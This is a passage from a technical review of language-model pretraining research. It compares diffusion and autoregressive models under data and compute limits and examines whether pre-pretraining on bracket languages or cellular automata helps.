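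Li et al. also changed the training hyperparameters, and their results suggest that gains from better data are largely independent of these settings. This supports findings about large differences between corpora, such as the range of 35% to 44% in MMLU accuracy that came from changing only the quality filter at 6.9 billion parameters. It is weaker support for findings about code, because a change of settings that leaves a 9-point gap mostly intact could still erase a relative gain of 3%.

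In a 2026 experiment, researchers took one published recipe and one public corpus from each year between 2019 and 2025 and trained models on all 49 combinations. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, and the corpora from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb. All runs used the same tokenizer, batch size and context length, and the researchers tuned the learning rates for most recipes. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions.

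At 10¹⁹ FLOPs, the largest budget, the 2025 corpus matched the performance of the 2019 corpus with a twelfth of the compute. The 2025 recipe reduced the compute by a factor of 3.7. In the grid of 49 models, trained at about a third of that budget, the sum of a recipe effect and a corpus effect explained 88% of the variation in scores. The researchers concluded that the two kinds of improvement are mostly independent.

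Their compute figures are more consistent with an interaction between recipe and corpus. If the gains multiplied, the new recipe and corpus together would reduce the compute needed by a factor of 12 × 3.7, or about 44. The measured joint gain was 1.57 times per year, or about 15 times over six years. Noise may explain part of the difference, since each combination in the grid had only one seed. The two measures are also guaranteed to agree only if scores rise by the same amount each time compute doubles. Still, a corpus can keep its rank under every recipe even if the size of its advantage changes.

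The budget is another reason for caution. By the 6ND estimate, Petty and colleagues used about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOPs for each competitive run, 30 times the largest budget here. Careful filtering may matter less for larger models, which have room to learn from poorer text too. Many recipe changes were also meant to keep large runs stable, a benefit that wouldn't appear in small runs.

One result of the experiment shows how much the choice of test matters, although the experiment did not vary code separately from the rest of the corpus. Training on the Pile, a mixture that includes GitHub code, patents and scientific papers, gave much worse results than training on OpenWebText. The researchers suspect that these sources help little on benchmarks made of ordinary English questions. No one has yet tested different shares of code under each of several training recipes. The best available evidence comes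 from Petty and colleagues and Aryabumi and colleagues, who used different text corpora, model sizes and settings but both found that a large share of code weakens knowledge of facts.

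## Diffusion and autoregressive models trained on the same data

In the BERT experiments, left-to-right training usually led at first, and masked training often overtook it later. The same question now arises for models that write text. Almost all chatbots are autoregressive, meaning they generate one token at a time from left to right. Diffusion language models instead learn to fill in masked text, so they can write several tokens at once. The claim that a diffusion model learns more than an autoregressive model from the same small corpus seems to conflict with the claim that it needs about 16 times as much compute. The studies behind both claims matched the corpus, the network and nearly all the settings, yet later experiments revised both results.

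### The two training methods

An autoregressive model such as GPT-1 learns to predict each token in a sequence from the tokens before it. When a sequence repeats in the next epoch, the prediction tasks are exactly the same.

Masked diffusion, the main kind of diffusion for text, can use nearly the same network, but with attention in both directions. For each sequence, the program draws a masking rate r at random between 0 and 1 and hides each token with probability r. The network then predicts the hidden tokens from the visible ones, and the loss is

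(1/r) Σ_{i hidden} −log p(xᵢ | visible tokens).

Dividing by r makes up for the smaller number of predictions at low masking rates. BERT's training always picked 15% of the tokens, whereas a diffusion model is trained at every rate, including on text that is almost entirely masked. It can therefore generate text by starting with only masks and filling in some positions at a time. The masks also change each epoch, so the model is rarely trained on the same prediction problem twice. For example, "The dog chased the cat" might become "the _ chased the _" in one epoch and "_ dog _ the cat" in the next.

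### Many passes over a small corpus

A model overfits when its loss on the training text keeps falling while its loss on new text rises, usually because it is memorising. Overfitting is a minor concern when the model sees each text only once, but a serious one when it trains on a small corpus dozens of times.

Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, trained 100 diffusion models and 100 autoregressive models, with 7 million to 2.5 billion parameters, on 25, 50 or 100 million unique tokens. On 100 million tokens, the best autoregressive model reached a validation loss of 3.71 after 50 epochs, and the best diffusion model reached 3.55 after 500. The autoregressive models overfitted with further training, while the diffusion models showed no sign of overfitting.

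They also estimated how much repeated text is worth. If a corpus has U unique tokens and training lasts E epochs, the equivalent amount of fresh text is

D′ = U + U·R·(1 − e^(−(E−1)/R)),

where a larger R means that repeats keep their value for longer. The fitted R was about 31 for autoregressive models and 494 for diffusion models. By this formula, 100 epochs over 100 million tokens are worth 3.1 billion fresh tokens to an autoregressive model and 9.1 billion to a diffusion model. The formula fitted the autoregressive runs less well, partly because it has no way to represent a loss that rises with more training.

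In *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern with larger models and corpora. They trained models with 1 billion parameters on 96 billion tokens in total, of which between 0.5 and 96 billion were unique. Diffusion models did better when the corpus was small, and one trained on 0.5 billion unique tokens roughly matched an autoregressive model trained on 1.5 billion. Diffusion models overtook autoregressive ones sooner when the models were larger, and later when the text was more plentiful or of better quality. After 480 epochs on 1 billion tokens, a diffusion model scored 56% on the common-sense test HellaSwag, compared with 41% for an autoregressive model. In longer runs on less text, diffusion models overfitted too, though much later than autoregressive ones.

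### Weight decay as a confound

Both groups acknowledged that their settings came from work on autoregressive models, and thought this would favour the autoregressive side if it favoured either. But the usual value of one of these settings, weight decay, suits training on fresh text. Weight decay shrinks every parameter slightly at each step:

θ ← θ − η(g + λθ),

where θ is a parameter, η the learning rate, g the gradient of the loss and λ the weight decay. Parameters that the training text does not keep reinforcing drift back towards zero, which makes it harder for the model to memorise individual passages. The standard value of λ is 0.1.

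In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (June 2026), Xu, Wu and colleagues repeated the comparison on 100 million unique tokens of web text, at the standard weight decay and at a much stronger one. The table gives validation losses for three model sizes.

| Model and weight decay | 140M | 257M | 664M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion, 0.1 | 3.65 | 3.60 | 3.68 |
| Autoregressive, 0.1 | 3.95 | 3.88 | 3.82 |
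| Diffusion, strong | 3.58 | 3.48 | 3.39 |
| Autoregressive, strong | 3.47 | 3.42 | 3.37 |

With a weight decay of 0.1, diffusion models do better at every size, as in 2025. With strong weight decay (0.8 for the smallest model and 1.6 for the other two), the autoregressive models are slightly ahead. Giving both kinds of model the same weight decay was unfair because the autoregressive models needed more protection from overfitting. Random masking already makes it harder for diffusion models to memorise the data, so a weight decay as low as 0.1 hurt them less.

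Strong weight decay also helped the diffusion models, especially the largest. With a weight decay of 0.1, the largest model did worse than the middle one and reached its best loss after 141 of 500 epochs, so it had overfitted. With strong weight decay, it did best. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) had warned that comparing autoregressive models at one low weight decay could also wrongly suggest that larger models are worse, since its 1.4-billion-parameter model needed a weight decay of 3.2 and its 300-million-parameter model needed 1.6.

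The retraining was not fully matched either. Xu and colleagues tuned the weight decay, learning rate and number of epochs together for the autoregressive models. They used the resulting weight decay for the diffusion models but otherwise kept the 2025 settings. At 257 million parameters, the tuned autoregressive model had a peak learning rate of 0.001, five times that of the diffusion model. Each step shrinks the parameters in proportion to the learning rate times the weight decay, so the same weight decay was five times as strong per step for the autoregressive model. The autoregressive model's fall in loss from 3.88 to 3.42 therefore reflects more than weight decay, and the diffusion model might also improve if it were tuned separately.

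Other experiments isolate weight decay better. Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*, trained 600-million-parameter models for 120 epochs on 3 billion unique tokens. Raising only the autoregressive model's weight decay from 0.1 to 0.5 increased its average on six benchmarks from 46.8% to 50.0%, above the diffusion model's 48.1%. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, increased it to 51.3%. These results show that the original autoregressive baseline was weak on benchmarks as well as on loss, but not that autoregressive models are better, because the diffusion model got neither change. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, also found that a weight decay of 1.0 reduced their fitted measure of overfitting by about 70%.

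The 2025 estimates of how long repeated data stays useful therefore need redoing with better-tuned models. So does another formula from Prabhudesai and colleagues, for the compute at which diffusion models overtake autoregressive ones. The formula's estimate is about 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs for 100 million unique tokens, rising 4.5-fold each time the corpus doubles. A stronger autoregressive baseline would raise this threshold, or might remove it.

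Even the 2026 baselines may not be final. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) reports that batch size and repacking the text into new sequences every epoch also affect the best loss a model can reach on repeated text. No one has yet repeated the comparison with strong weight decay at the largest scales Ni and colleagues used, up to 8 billion parameters.

### Why diffusion models resist overfitting

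Ni and colleagues proposed three reasons for diffusion's advantage. Diffusion models learn to predict text in any order, they use far more compute on each piece of text, and random masking turns every sequence into many different training examples. Masking 10% of an autoregressive model's input helped, as did dropout, but neither was enough to match diffusion.

Prabhudesai and colleagues favoured the first reason. In their runs, training on several fixed orderings of each sequence lowered the autoregressive loss, but neither input-token masking nor attention dropout did. With 16 orderings, the loss came close to that of diffusion.

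The results of Gao and colleagues point to masking instead. They trained an autoregressive model on randomly masked input, as in diffusion training, but kept its left-to-right objective. It averaged 48.0% on the benchmarks, about the same as the full diffusion model. Prediction in any order therefore seems unnecessary, at least in their setup. One likely reason for the disagreement is that they drew a new masking rate for every sequence, as diffusion training does, while the other two groups used fixed rates.

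The two explanations are compatible, because masking and reordering both prevent the model from training on the same prediction task again. In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested several such changes on a 150-million-parameter autoregressive model with 75 million unique tokens. With ordinary training, loss reached a minimum of 4.015 at epoch 16 and then rose. Reversing half the sequences lowered the minimum to 3.910, and replacing 15% of the input tokens with random ones lowered it to 3.841. The best combination of changes reached 3.805. But the weight decay in these runs was only 0.033, so much of the gain might disappear against a well-regularised baseline.

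Xu and colleagues measured how much masking helps when weight decay is already strong by training autoregressive models on both the clean text and a randomly masked copy. This lowered the loss by about 0.006 at 72 million parameters and by 0.03 at 1.4 billion, and the gain appeared with every random seed. They estimate that it is equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much unique text. Masking therefore provides a benefit beyond that of weight decay, but the larger gain is still only about a tenth of the 0.28 by which diffusion had led at 257 million parameters.

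### The 16-fold figure

The claim about compute comes from Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling up Masked Diffusion Models on Text*. They trained both kinds of model with budgets from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ FLOPs on a corpus of 627 billion tokens, so no model repeated any text. Using the compute-optimal model size for each budget, they found that diffusion models needed about 16 times as much compute as autoregressive models to reach the same validation loss. *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reproduced this figure and lowered it to about 14 with a less noisy version of the training loss.

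Such multiples exaggerate small differences in loss, because loss falls very slowly with compute. In October 2026, Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models*, fitted the autoregressive loss as

L = 40.95 × C^(−0.0618).

On this curve, a model needs about 17% more compute to lower its loss by 1%. A small error in measuring the loss of diffusion models therefore causes a large error in the compute multiple, and the usual method overstates their loss.

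### Scoring by a bound and by exact likelihood

An autoregressive model gives each text one probability, the product of its next-token probabilities. A diffusion model can produce the same text in many orders, and because its predictions are imperfect, the product depends on the order. Summing the probabilities over all orders is infeasible for long texts. Nie and colleagues, like most researchers, instead averaged the loss over random orders, which gives an upper bound on the true loss.

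Suppose a model gives a two-word text a probability of 1/16 if it fills in the first word first and 1/64 if it fills in the second word first. The losses are 4 and 6 bits, so the bound is their average, 5 bits. If the model picks its order by tossing a coin, it produces the text with probability (1/16 + 1/64)/2, a loss of 4.7 bits. If it always starts with the first word, the loss is 4 bits. The bound is too high even for a model that uses random orders, and leading diffusion models don't use random orders.

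Most masked diffusion models choose which position to fill next by a fixed rule, such as picking the one where the model is most confident. *DUEL* (Turok, Schiff and colleagues, 2026) showed that this makes the exact probability of a text easy to compute. The scoring program starts with every token hidden and uses the rule to choose a position. It records the probability the model gives the correct token there, reveals that token, and repeats until the text is complete. The probabilities of all possible texts add up to 1 because the order depends only on tokens already revealed.

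Turok and colleagues rescored Nie and colleagues' original models in this way, filling in positions from left to right. At 10²⁰ FLOPs, the multiple fell from 15.9 to 9.4. Wang and colleagues trained new models and used the confidence rule, and their multiple fell from 17.8 to 12.8. The two studies also count compute and estimate the multiple from the curves differently, so the different rules may not fully explain why the first correction is larger.

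Exact scoring corrects the measurement without changing the checkpoints. But each exact score depends on the rule for generating text as well as on the model. Both scaling studies scored one token at a time, which is the slowest way to generate. The main attraction of diffusion is filling in several tokens at once, but this would probably give a higher loss because the model predicts those tokens independently of one another.

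### Changing the model

The rest of the reduction comes from comparing different models. Wang and colleagues trained about 1,700 models of ten designs, all on fresh text, and fitted curves to runs of up to 10²⁰ FLOPs. The table gives the compute multiple at the largest budget used for the curves.

| Design | Scored by the bound | Exact likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion over the full text | 17.8 | 12.8 |
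| Block diffusion, 32 tokens | 16.5 | 9.6 |
| Encoder-decoder, blocks of 32 | 12.0 | 7.8 |
| Encoder-decoder, blocks of 8 | 7.1 | 4.6 |
| Encoder-decoder, blocks of 4 | 4.2 | 3.0 |

Block diffusion divides the text into blocks, generates them from left to right, and uses diffusion only within each block. In an ordinary network, this roughly doubles the compute needed for a training step, because the network must process both a clean and a masked copy of the text. The encoder-decoder design avoids much of this extra compute by using one part of the network to process the finished text and another to fill in the current block.

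In the table, the scoring method varies across each row and the model design varies down each column. The measured effect of design depends on the scoring method. Switching from full-text to block diffusion lowers the multiple by about 7% when scored by the bound (17.8 to 16.5) but by 25% when scored exactly (12.8 to 9.6), so researchers who relied on the bound would have underrated block diffusion.

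For the kind of model that Nie and colleagues studied, the corrected multiple is 12.8, or 9.4 in the other rescoring, so the figure of 3.0 does not mean that the original 16 was wrong by a factor of five. Smaller blocks make a diffusion model more like an autoregressive one, since a block of one token leaves only left-to-right prediction. With blocks of four, the model can generate at most four tokens in one pass, so part of the saving in training comes from giving up generation speed.

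Wang and colleagues used one random seed, one learning rate and a weight decay of 0.1 for all models. Weight decay is less of a concern on fresh text, but Porian and colleagues showed that an untuned learning rate can distort scaling laws, and the best learning rate may differ between diffusion and autoregressive models. Wang and colleagues also gave the encoder-decoder models extra tuning by trying several ways of dividing the layers between encoder and decoder and keeping the best. This probably matters little, since similar divisions gave almost the same loss. At three times the largest budget used in the fit, all the losses were about 1% higher than predicted, but the gap between the autoregressive and encoder-decoder models was within 2% of the prediction, which supports the comparison.

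### Two different budgets

The claims are compatible because the studies limited different resources. Prabhudesai et al. and Ni et al. limited the number of unique tokens and allowed as much compute as the models could use, while Nie et al. and Wang et al. limited compute and supplied all the fresh text the models needed. Ni et al. also found that autoregressive models won when unique text was plentiful, and they estimated that diffusion needs over 100 times as much compute to get the most out of a small corpus.

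Prabhudesai and colleagues objected that the 16-fold figure combines the need for compute with the need for data, because a larger budget in that experiment also brings more text. Published scaling laws suggest that with 16 times the compute, the best autoregressive model would be about four times as large. Nie and colleagues found that the best diffusion model is half the size of the best autoregressive one at the same budget, so it would be only twice as large as the original autoregressive model and would train on eight times as much text. When no more text is available, extra training has to repeat the same text, and the useful question becomes how much a model gains from the repeats.

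In the June 2026 retraining, the tuned 257-million-parameter autoregressive model made 16 passes through the corpus, while the diffusion schedule allowed for 500. Diffusion came close to the autoregressive loss on the same corpus, but it therefore used up to about 30 times as much compute.

Xu and colleagues scored diffusion by the bound, so exact scoring could still reverse the order in that experiment. Exact scoring lowered the loss of Nie and colleagues' models by 0.05 to 0.07. A similar correction to Xu and colleagues' results would make the two kinds of model about equal at 257 million parameters, where the autoregressive lead was 0.06, and would put diffusion slightly ahead at 664 million, where the lead was 0.02.

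## Training on formal languages before natural language

Diffusion training gets more out of a small corpus by masking it differently on every pass. Another approach is to train a model on strings from a simple program, such as sequences of brackets, before training it on text. Researchers call this first phase pre-pretraining. The strings contain no words or facts, and a program can generate unlimited numbers of them.

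Two groups reported that a short phase of training on formal languages greatly reduces the natural-language text a model needs. Three more groups tested the idea in 2026. One found that the outcome often depends on the random seed. Another found lasting gains in models of up to 7 billion parameters. The third found that using the same compute to train on ordinary text works at least as well.

### Brackets and cellular automata

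A formal language is a set of strings that follow an exact rule. In the simplest bracket language, every opening bracket needs a closing one after it, as in ((())). When there are several kinds of bracket, they can be nested or interleaved. Nested brackets close in the reverse of the order they opened, as in ( [ { } ] ). Interleaved brackets must all close too, but the pairs may cross, as in ( [ { ] ) }.

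Natural languages contain both nested and crossing dependencies. In "the dogs that my walrus likes do wait", the pair "walrus" and "likes" sits inside the pair "dogs" and "do". In some Swiss German sentences, such pairs cross.

Interleaved brackets are easier to keep track of. For each kind of bracket k, let

d_k(i) = (number of k opened up to position i) − (number of k closed up to position i).

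A string is valid if d_k, the number of opening minus closing brackets of kind k so far, never falls below zero and ends at zero for every k, so a running count for each kind is enough to check validity. In a nested string, the most recently opened bracket must also close first, which these counts can't check.

A cellular automaton is a row or grid of cells that all update at once according to the same local rule. Take a ring of five cells in which a cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its two neighbours was 1, and otherwise becomes 0. Starting from 00100, the next rows are 01010 and 10001. A model that has learned the rule from these rows can predict the next one, 11011. In a neural cellular automaton, the rule is a small neural network.

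### A third fewer tokens

Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025), in *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, expected a formal language to help if it had hierarchical dependencies like those in natural language and if transformers could learn its rule well enough to apply it to longer strings than those in training. Interleaved brackets meet both conditions, according to theoretical work on what transformers can compute.

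They began with Pythia models of 160 million parameters, training them on a formal language for 500 to 4,000 steps and then on about 665 million tokens of web text. Interleaved brackets lowered the loss on text the most and needed only 500 steps (about 33 million tokens), while nested brackets worked best after 1,000 steps. Longer phases gave worse results. Both languages beat a control that spent its first phase on other web text. A 500-step phase on random strings raised the loss, so the benefit depends on what the first phase contains. Strings generated by a simple model of the brackets' three-token sequences also did worse than the real brackets, so the long-range rule matters as well as the local patterns.

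The best-known result comes from a model with 1 billion parameters. Without brackets, it trained on 1.63 billion tokens of text. With brackets first, it reached the same loss after 1.10 billion tokens, including the brackets, a saving of

1 − 1.10/1.63 ≈ 33%.

Each bracket token replaced about 17 tokens of text, but *Rethinking Pre-Pretraining* (Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2026) points out that the models' final losses differed by only about 0.6%. A small difference in loss can look like a large saving, as with the compute multiples for diffusion models. The result also comes from a single pair of runs, with fewer than two tokens of text per parameter.

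Hu and colleagues credited the gain to a bias towards grammar. Models that had trained on brackets scored higher on BLiMP, a test of grammatical minimal pairs, while the web-text control did not. However, a copying language, with strings such as 123123, also improved BLiMP scores, even though it has no hierarchy and did not lower the loss on text.

Their other evidence came from the network's attention heads. After the bracket phase, they looked for half of the heads that could handle brackets with little help from the rest. They then trained the whole network on text and switched off the other half. This did less damage than switching off a random half, so the network was still relying on the heads it had used for brackets. This doesn't show that the reuse caused the lower loss, because the heads a network trains first might remain important whatever they learned.

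### Automata instead of brackets

Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, used a 12-by-12 grid whose cells have ten possible states. Each sequence lists successive grids, and for each one they drew a new random neural network as the rule for updating the grid. They turned each two-by-two block of cells into one token, so a grid became 36 tokens plus a start and an end marker. They discarded rules whose output a standard compression program could shrink to less than half its size. Because every sequence has its own rule, a model has to infer the rule from the earlier grids.

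Training first on 164 million automaton tokens lowered perplexity on web text, mathematics and code by about 4% to 6% in most comparisons. The models reached the baseline's final perplexity 1.3 to 1.6 times as fast. The largest model, with 3 billion parameters and 98 billion tokens of text training, had a perplexity 6% lower than the baseline's. The gain on GSM8K's mathematics problems was smaller, from 36.6% to 37.9% when the model had 32 attempts at each problem.

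Training first on automata even worked better than training first on 1.6 billion tokens of educational web text. Lee and colleagues suggest that early training on text teaches mostly shallow word patterns, while with automata the model has to infer rules from context. Resetting the attention layers after the automaton phase removed more of the benefit than resetting other layers. The trained networks also had far more attention heads that locate earlier occurrences of the current token.

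They tuned the learning rate and weight decay for each method. They also compared training on automata first with starting from weights designed to imitate simple statistics of a trained network, and training on automata did better. This makes it less likely that the automata training helps only by giving the weights convenient statistics, but it does not show that the ordinary baseline started from good weights.

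### Different seeds, different results

In *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining*, Riazhskykh, Luu and Bojar (2026) tested whether training on brackets first also helps with languages other than English. They trained models on Albanian, Czech, Danish, Dutch, English and Finnish, using three model sizes, two tokenizers, four bracket languages (nested or interleaved, with 64 or 128 kinds of bracket) and three seeds per setup. Each run used about 33 million tokens of brackets and 655 million of text, similar to the smaller experiments of Hu and colleagues.

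The table covers their smallest models. For each language there are eight setups, one for every combination of bracket language and tokenizer.

| Language | All three seeds gain | Seeds disagree | All three seeds lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Danish | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| Czech | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Dutch | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Finnish | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Albanian | 1 | 6 | 1 |

If brackets had no effect and each run were equally likely to gain or lose, the expected row would be 1, 6 and 1. The Albanian row matches this exactly, while the English row is far from it. The setups in a row are not independent, because different bracket languages share baseline runs, but the English result agrees with the earlier studies. In the other five languages, the seeds disagreed in 21 of 40 setups, so a researcher with one run of each setup could easily have reported a gain or loss that another seed would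 reverse.

The tokenizer also had a large effect. In those five languages, all three seeds gained in 11 of 20 setups with Llama's tokenizer but only 2 of 20 with Gemma's. One possible reason is that the two tokenizers turned the same brackets into different training data. Riazhskykh and colleagues wrote each bracket as a number, and Gemma's tokenizer splits numbers into digits, so a closing bracket written as 209 becomes three tokens. Llama's tokenizer does not split numbers this way.

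One setup, which combined nested brackets of 128 kinds with Llama's tokenizer and the smallest model, gave a consistent gain in all six languages. That would be very unlikely if brackets never helped. But larger models gave mixed results. The researchers had expected the frequency of crossing dependencies in a language to matter for interleaved brackets, but it had no stable relation to the size of the gain. They used the same learning rate for all models, so some of the variation between setups could also come from tuning.

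### Longer training and larger models

*Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues, 2026) used far more text than the bracket studies above and much larger batches (2.1 million tokens, compared with about 65,000). The researchers trained models with 500 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens from each of four corpora. Some models first trained for 500 steps, or about 1 billion tokens, on interleaved brackets.

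The scores are averages across ten benchmarks over the second half of each run. Starting with brackets raised the average by 0.8 points at 500 million parameters, 1.4 at 1 billion and 1.3 at 3 billion. Spending the extra 500 steps on ordinary text instead changed it by −0.2, 0.4 and 0.2 points. Only the 3-billion-parameter model on a corpus called Marin was repeated with three seeds, and its gains were 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points. Seeds mattered much less here than in the smaller experiments, possibly because of the larger batches.

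The advantage also lasted as models with 3 billion parameters trained on up to 100 billion tokens from two corpora, and a model with 7 billion parameters trained on up to 75.5 billion. The models that started with brackets led at all 14 points of comparison. On Marin, the 3-billion-parameter model that started with brackets averaged 62.3 after 63 billion tokens, while its baseline averaged 62.0 after 84 billion. The 7-billion-parameter model had a smaller average lead of 0.6 points, but it also trained on fewer tokens per parameter.

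The gain depended on the corpus. Raising the share of mathematics in Marin from 1.3% to 17% left the gain at about 2 points, even though the many nested structures in code and mathematics might have made brackets redundant. Removing all web text reduced the gain to 0.2. Yamaguchi and colleagues also found no gain on the OLMo3 corpus at 3 billion parameters, which they could not explain. The baseline there averaged 42.8, below the 43.7 of the 1-billion-parameter baseline on the same corpus, so something other than the lack of brackets was probably limiting that run.

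### Grammar or retrieval?

Yamaguchi and colleagues found little sign that benchmark gains from training on brackets came with higher BLiMP scores, as they should if brackets teach a model grammar. BLiMP scores rose in 9 of the 12 combinations of size and corpus, but the average rise was larger than its own variation between checkpoints in only one. After 100 billion tokens of web text, one model that had started with brackets was 1.6 points ahead of its baseline on the ten benchmarks, but it scored 64% on BLiMP and the baseline scored 80%.

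Results were more consistent on a test of long-range retrieval, in which a list of nouns appears twice in a text and the model should give the second list a high probability. Training on brackets lowered the loss on this test in all 12 combinations. The gains were also largest on benchmarks that depend on the preceding passage, such as Lambada. Yamaguchi and colleagues therefore think brackets teach a model to find specific earlier tokens. Automata improved both retrieval and the benchmarks about as much as brackets did, even though their patterns do not nest.

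This is better supported than the grammar explanation, but there are several problems with it:

- The retrieval score is the average loss over the whole text, including the first list. A model that simply predicts text better will also improve on it.
- In one of the three repeated runs on Marin, retrieval got slightly worse, yet the benchmark gain was still 1.9 points.
- A model can predict interleaved brackets by keeping a count for each kind, so it does not have to find the position of any particular bracket.

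The researchers' main contrasting case is Set, a task in which a model repeats a list without its duplicates, turning 1 2 2 into 1 2. Training on Set first lowered benchmark scores by 7.2 points on average. The researchers argue that Set requires only a record of which tokens have appeared, but the answer has to keep the original order, so a model probably needs to look back through the list to find the next item. The drop in scores also varied greatly between checkpoints, which could mean that training on Set made later training unstable.

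Stern and colleagues question whether much of what a model learns from synthetic data lasts. Their models began to get worse at predicting brackets, automata and, in another experiment, computer code as soon as training switched to text. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the findings about attention heads, because a head can stay useful after the network has lost the ability to predict brackets. Keeping synthetic data at 5% of every batch throughout training preserved the models' ability to predict it but did not clearly improve their predictions of natural language.

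### A gain that depended on the starting weights

All of these studies compare a pre-pretrained model with a baseline that starts from random weights. The rule for drawing those weights, called the initialization, is part of the configuration. Earlier studies had kept it fixed, but Stern and colleagues changed it.

Stern and colleagues first reproduced one of the automaton experiments, with a 400-million-parameter model and about 9 billion tokens of web text. Lee and colleagues had initialized the embeddings with a standard deviation of 1 and the rest of the network with 0.02. With these settings, the automaton phase lowered perplexity by 5.4%. Lee and colleagues had reported 8.6%, but some details of their model were not public, so Stern and colleagues had to guess them. Stern and colleagues then initialized the embeddings with a standard deviation of 0.02 as well. This lowered the baseline's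 perplexity by 9.0%, and the automaton phase no longer made any measurable difference.

With the original baseline's perplexity scaled to 100, pretraining on automata lowered it to 94.6. Smaller initial embeddings alone lowered it to 91.0, and using both gave about the same result. The benefit of automata therefore depended on a poor choice of starting weights, at least for this model. One plausible explanation, which the experiment did not test, is that the original embeddings were too large relative to the layers' outputs. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running vector that starts as the embedding, so if the embedding is very large, the layers' early outputs hardly change it. A network already trained on automata may have developed larger weights and so be less affected.

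The researchers did not search again for the best amount of automaton training with the smaller embeddings, so a different amount might still have helped. In their next experiments, they tuned each method for each initialization. They trained 336-million-parameter models on 50 million, 100 million or 1 billion tokens of text, with an extra phase of training on brackets or automata. They tried three initializations, including a "spectral" one that scales each layer's weights according to the layer's dimensions.

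At 50 and 100 million tokens, both kinds of synthetic data lowered the loss below that of the best baseline. For 100 million tokens of text, the best bracket phase was ten times as long as the text. At 1 billion tokens, the gain disappeared with the spectral initialization but remained with the other two initializations. The spectral initialization also gave every method its lowest loss at that budget, so better starting weights helped more than synthetic data.

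### The same compute spent on text

Those experiments were additive, but Stern and colleagues also ran compute-matched ones, in which 1%, 5% or 10% of the compute went to synthetic data. They used the spectral initialization throughout. None of the three synthetic languages (brackets, automata, and one about names and their values) gave a lower loss on text than training on text alone.

The table shows their results when fresh text was plentiful. Loss is in bits per byte, which allows comparisons between tokenizers.

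| Training | 10¹⁸ FLOPs | 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs | 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.9794 | 0.9234 | 0.8733 |
| 5% interleaved brackets | 0.9828 | 0.9270 | 0.8763 |
| 5% automata | 0.9830 | 0.9272 | 0.8765 |

The differences are small, but the baseline's scaling helps to interpret them. Its loss falls roughly as C^(−0.052), so cutting the smallest budget by 5% would raise the loss to about 0.982, close to the 0.983 reached with brackets and automata. At these budgets, the synthetic phase was therefore about as useful as no training.

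The same group also tested scarce text, with 100 million unique tokens and 10¹⁸ FLOPs. Repeating the text beat every synthetic alternative, so the extra bracket phase that had helped with this amount of text was a worse use of compute than more passes over the text. However, the baseline made only about three passes by the 6ND estimate, and earlier work had found that up to four passes are nearly as good as fresh text. The result may not hold when the alternative to synthetic data is dozens of passes, as in the diffusion experiments.

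In the longest runs, models with 881 million parameters were trained on 50 billion tokens, 1% of which were brackets or automata. The baseline scored 26.3 on a collection of 22 benchmarks, compared with 26.4 for automata and 26.2 for brackets.

### Why the two largest studies disagree

Yamaguchi and colleagues recommend brackets as a low-compute addition to pretraining, while Stern and colleagues see little benefit in a separate synthetic phase. Their experiments differ in many ways.

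| | Yamaguchi and colleagues | Stern and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 500 million to 7 billion | 179 to 881 million |
| Natural-language tokens | 21 to 100 billion | 50 million to 50 billion |
| Synthetic phase | Added to the text | Added to the text, or taken from a fixed budget |
| Batch size on text | 2.1 million tokens | About 65,000 to 262,000 tokens |
| Optimizer | AdamW | Muon for most weights, AdamW for embeddings |
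| Learning rate | Same up to 3 billion parameters, lower at 7 billion | Tuned for each method |
| Initialization | One scheme, scale not reported | Three schemes for added phases, spectral for fixed budgets |
| Embeddings after the synthetic phase | Kept | Drawn again |
| Text control | Separate phase, then a restart of the optimizer and schedule | One continuous schedule |
| Main measure | Ten benchmarks, no validation loss | Validation loss, plus 22 benchmarks |

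Model size and training length can't fully explain the two studies' different results, because the studies overlap in both. Training on brackets first helped a 1-billion-parameter model with 21 billion tokens in one study, but made no difference to an 881-million-parameter model with 50 billion in the other.

The extra compute also explains little of the gain. Training on brackets added about 5% to the 21-billion-token runs. In the longer runs with 3 billion parameters, doubling the text from 21 to 42 billion tokens raised the baseline's benchmark average by about 3.6 points, so another 5% of text should add roughly a quarter of a point. That is much less than the average gain of 1.3 points.

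The control run matters more for the claim that brackets are better than text. Stern and colleagues found that restarting the optimizer between two phases of text raised the final loss, so the separate text phase in the other study was probably a weak control. Lee and colleagues also ran their text control as a separate phase, which may partly explain why 164 million automaton tokens beat 1.6 billion text tokens. But a weak control doesn't explain why brackets beat the ordinary baseline, which trained without interruption.

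The number of updates doesn't explain the disagreement. A larger batch means fewer updates for the same number of tokens, which could preserve an early advantage. But the run with 100 billion tokens kept its gain after almost 48,000 updates, while with the spectral initialization the gain was gone after 1 billion tokens, or about 3,800 updates. Batch size may still matter because it also affects which learning rate is best.

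The choice of measure could explain part of the difference in results. Models with the same loss can have different benchmark scores, and Yamaguchi and colleagues reported no validation loss. However, six of their ten benchmarks were among the 22 on which Stern and colleagues found no difference. Averaging those six with 16 other tasks could have hidden a small gain, but probably not a broad one.

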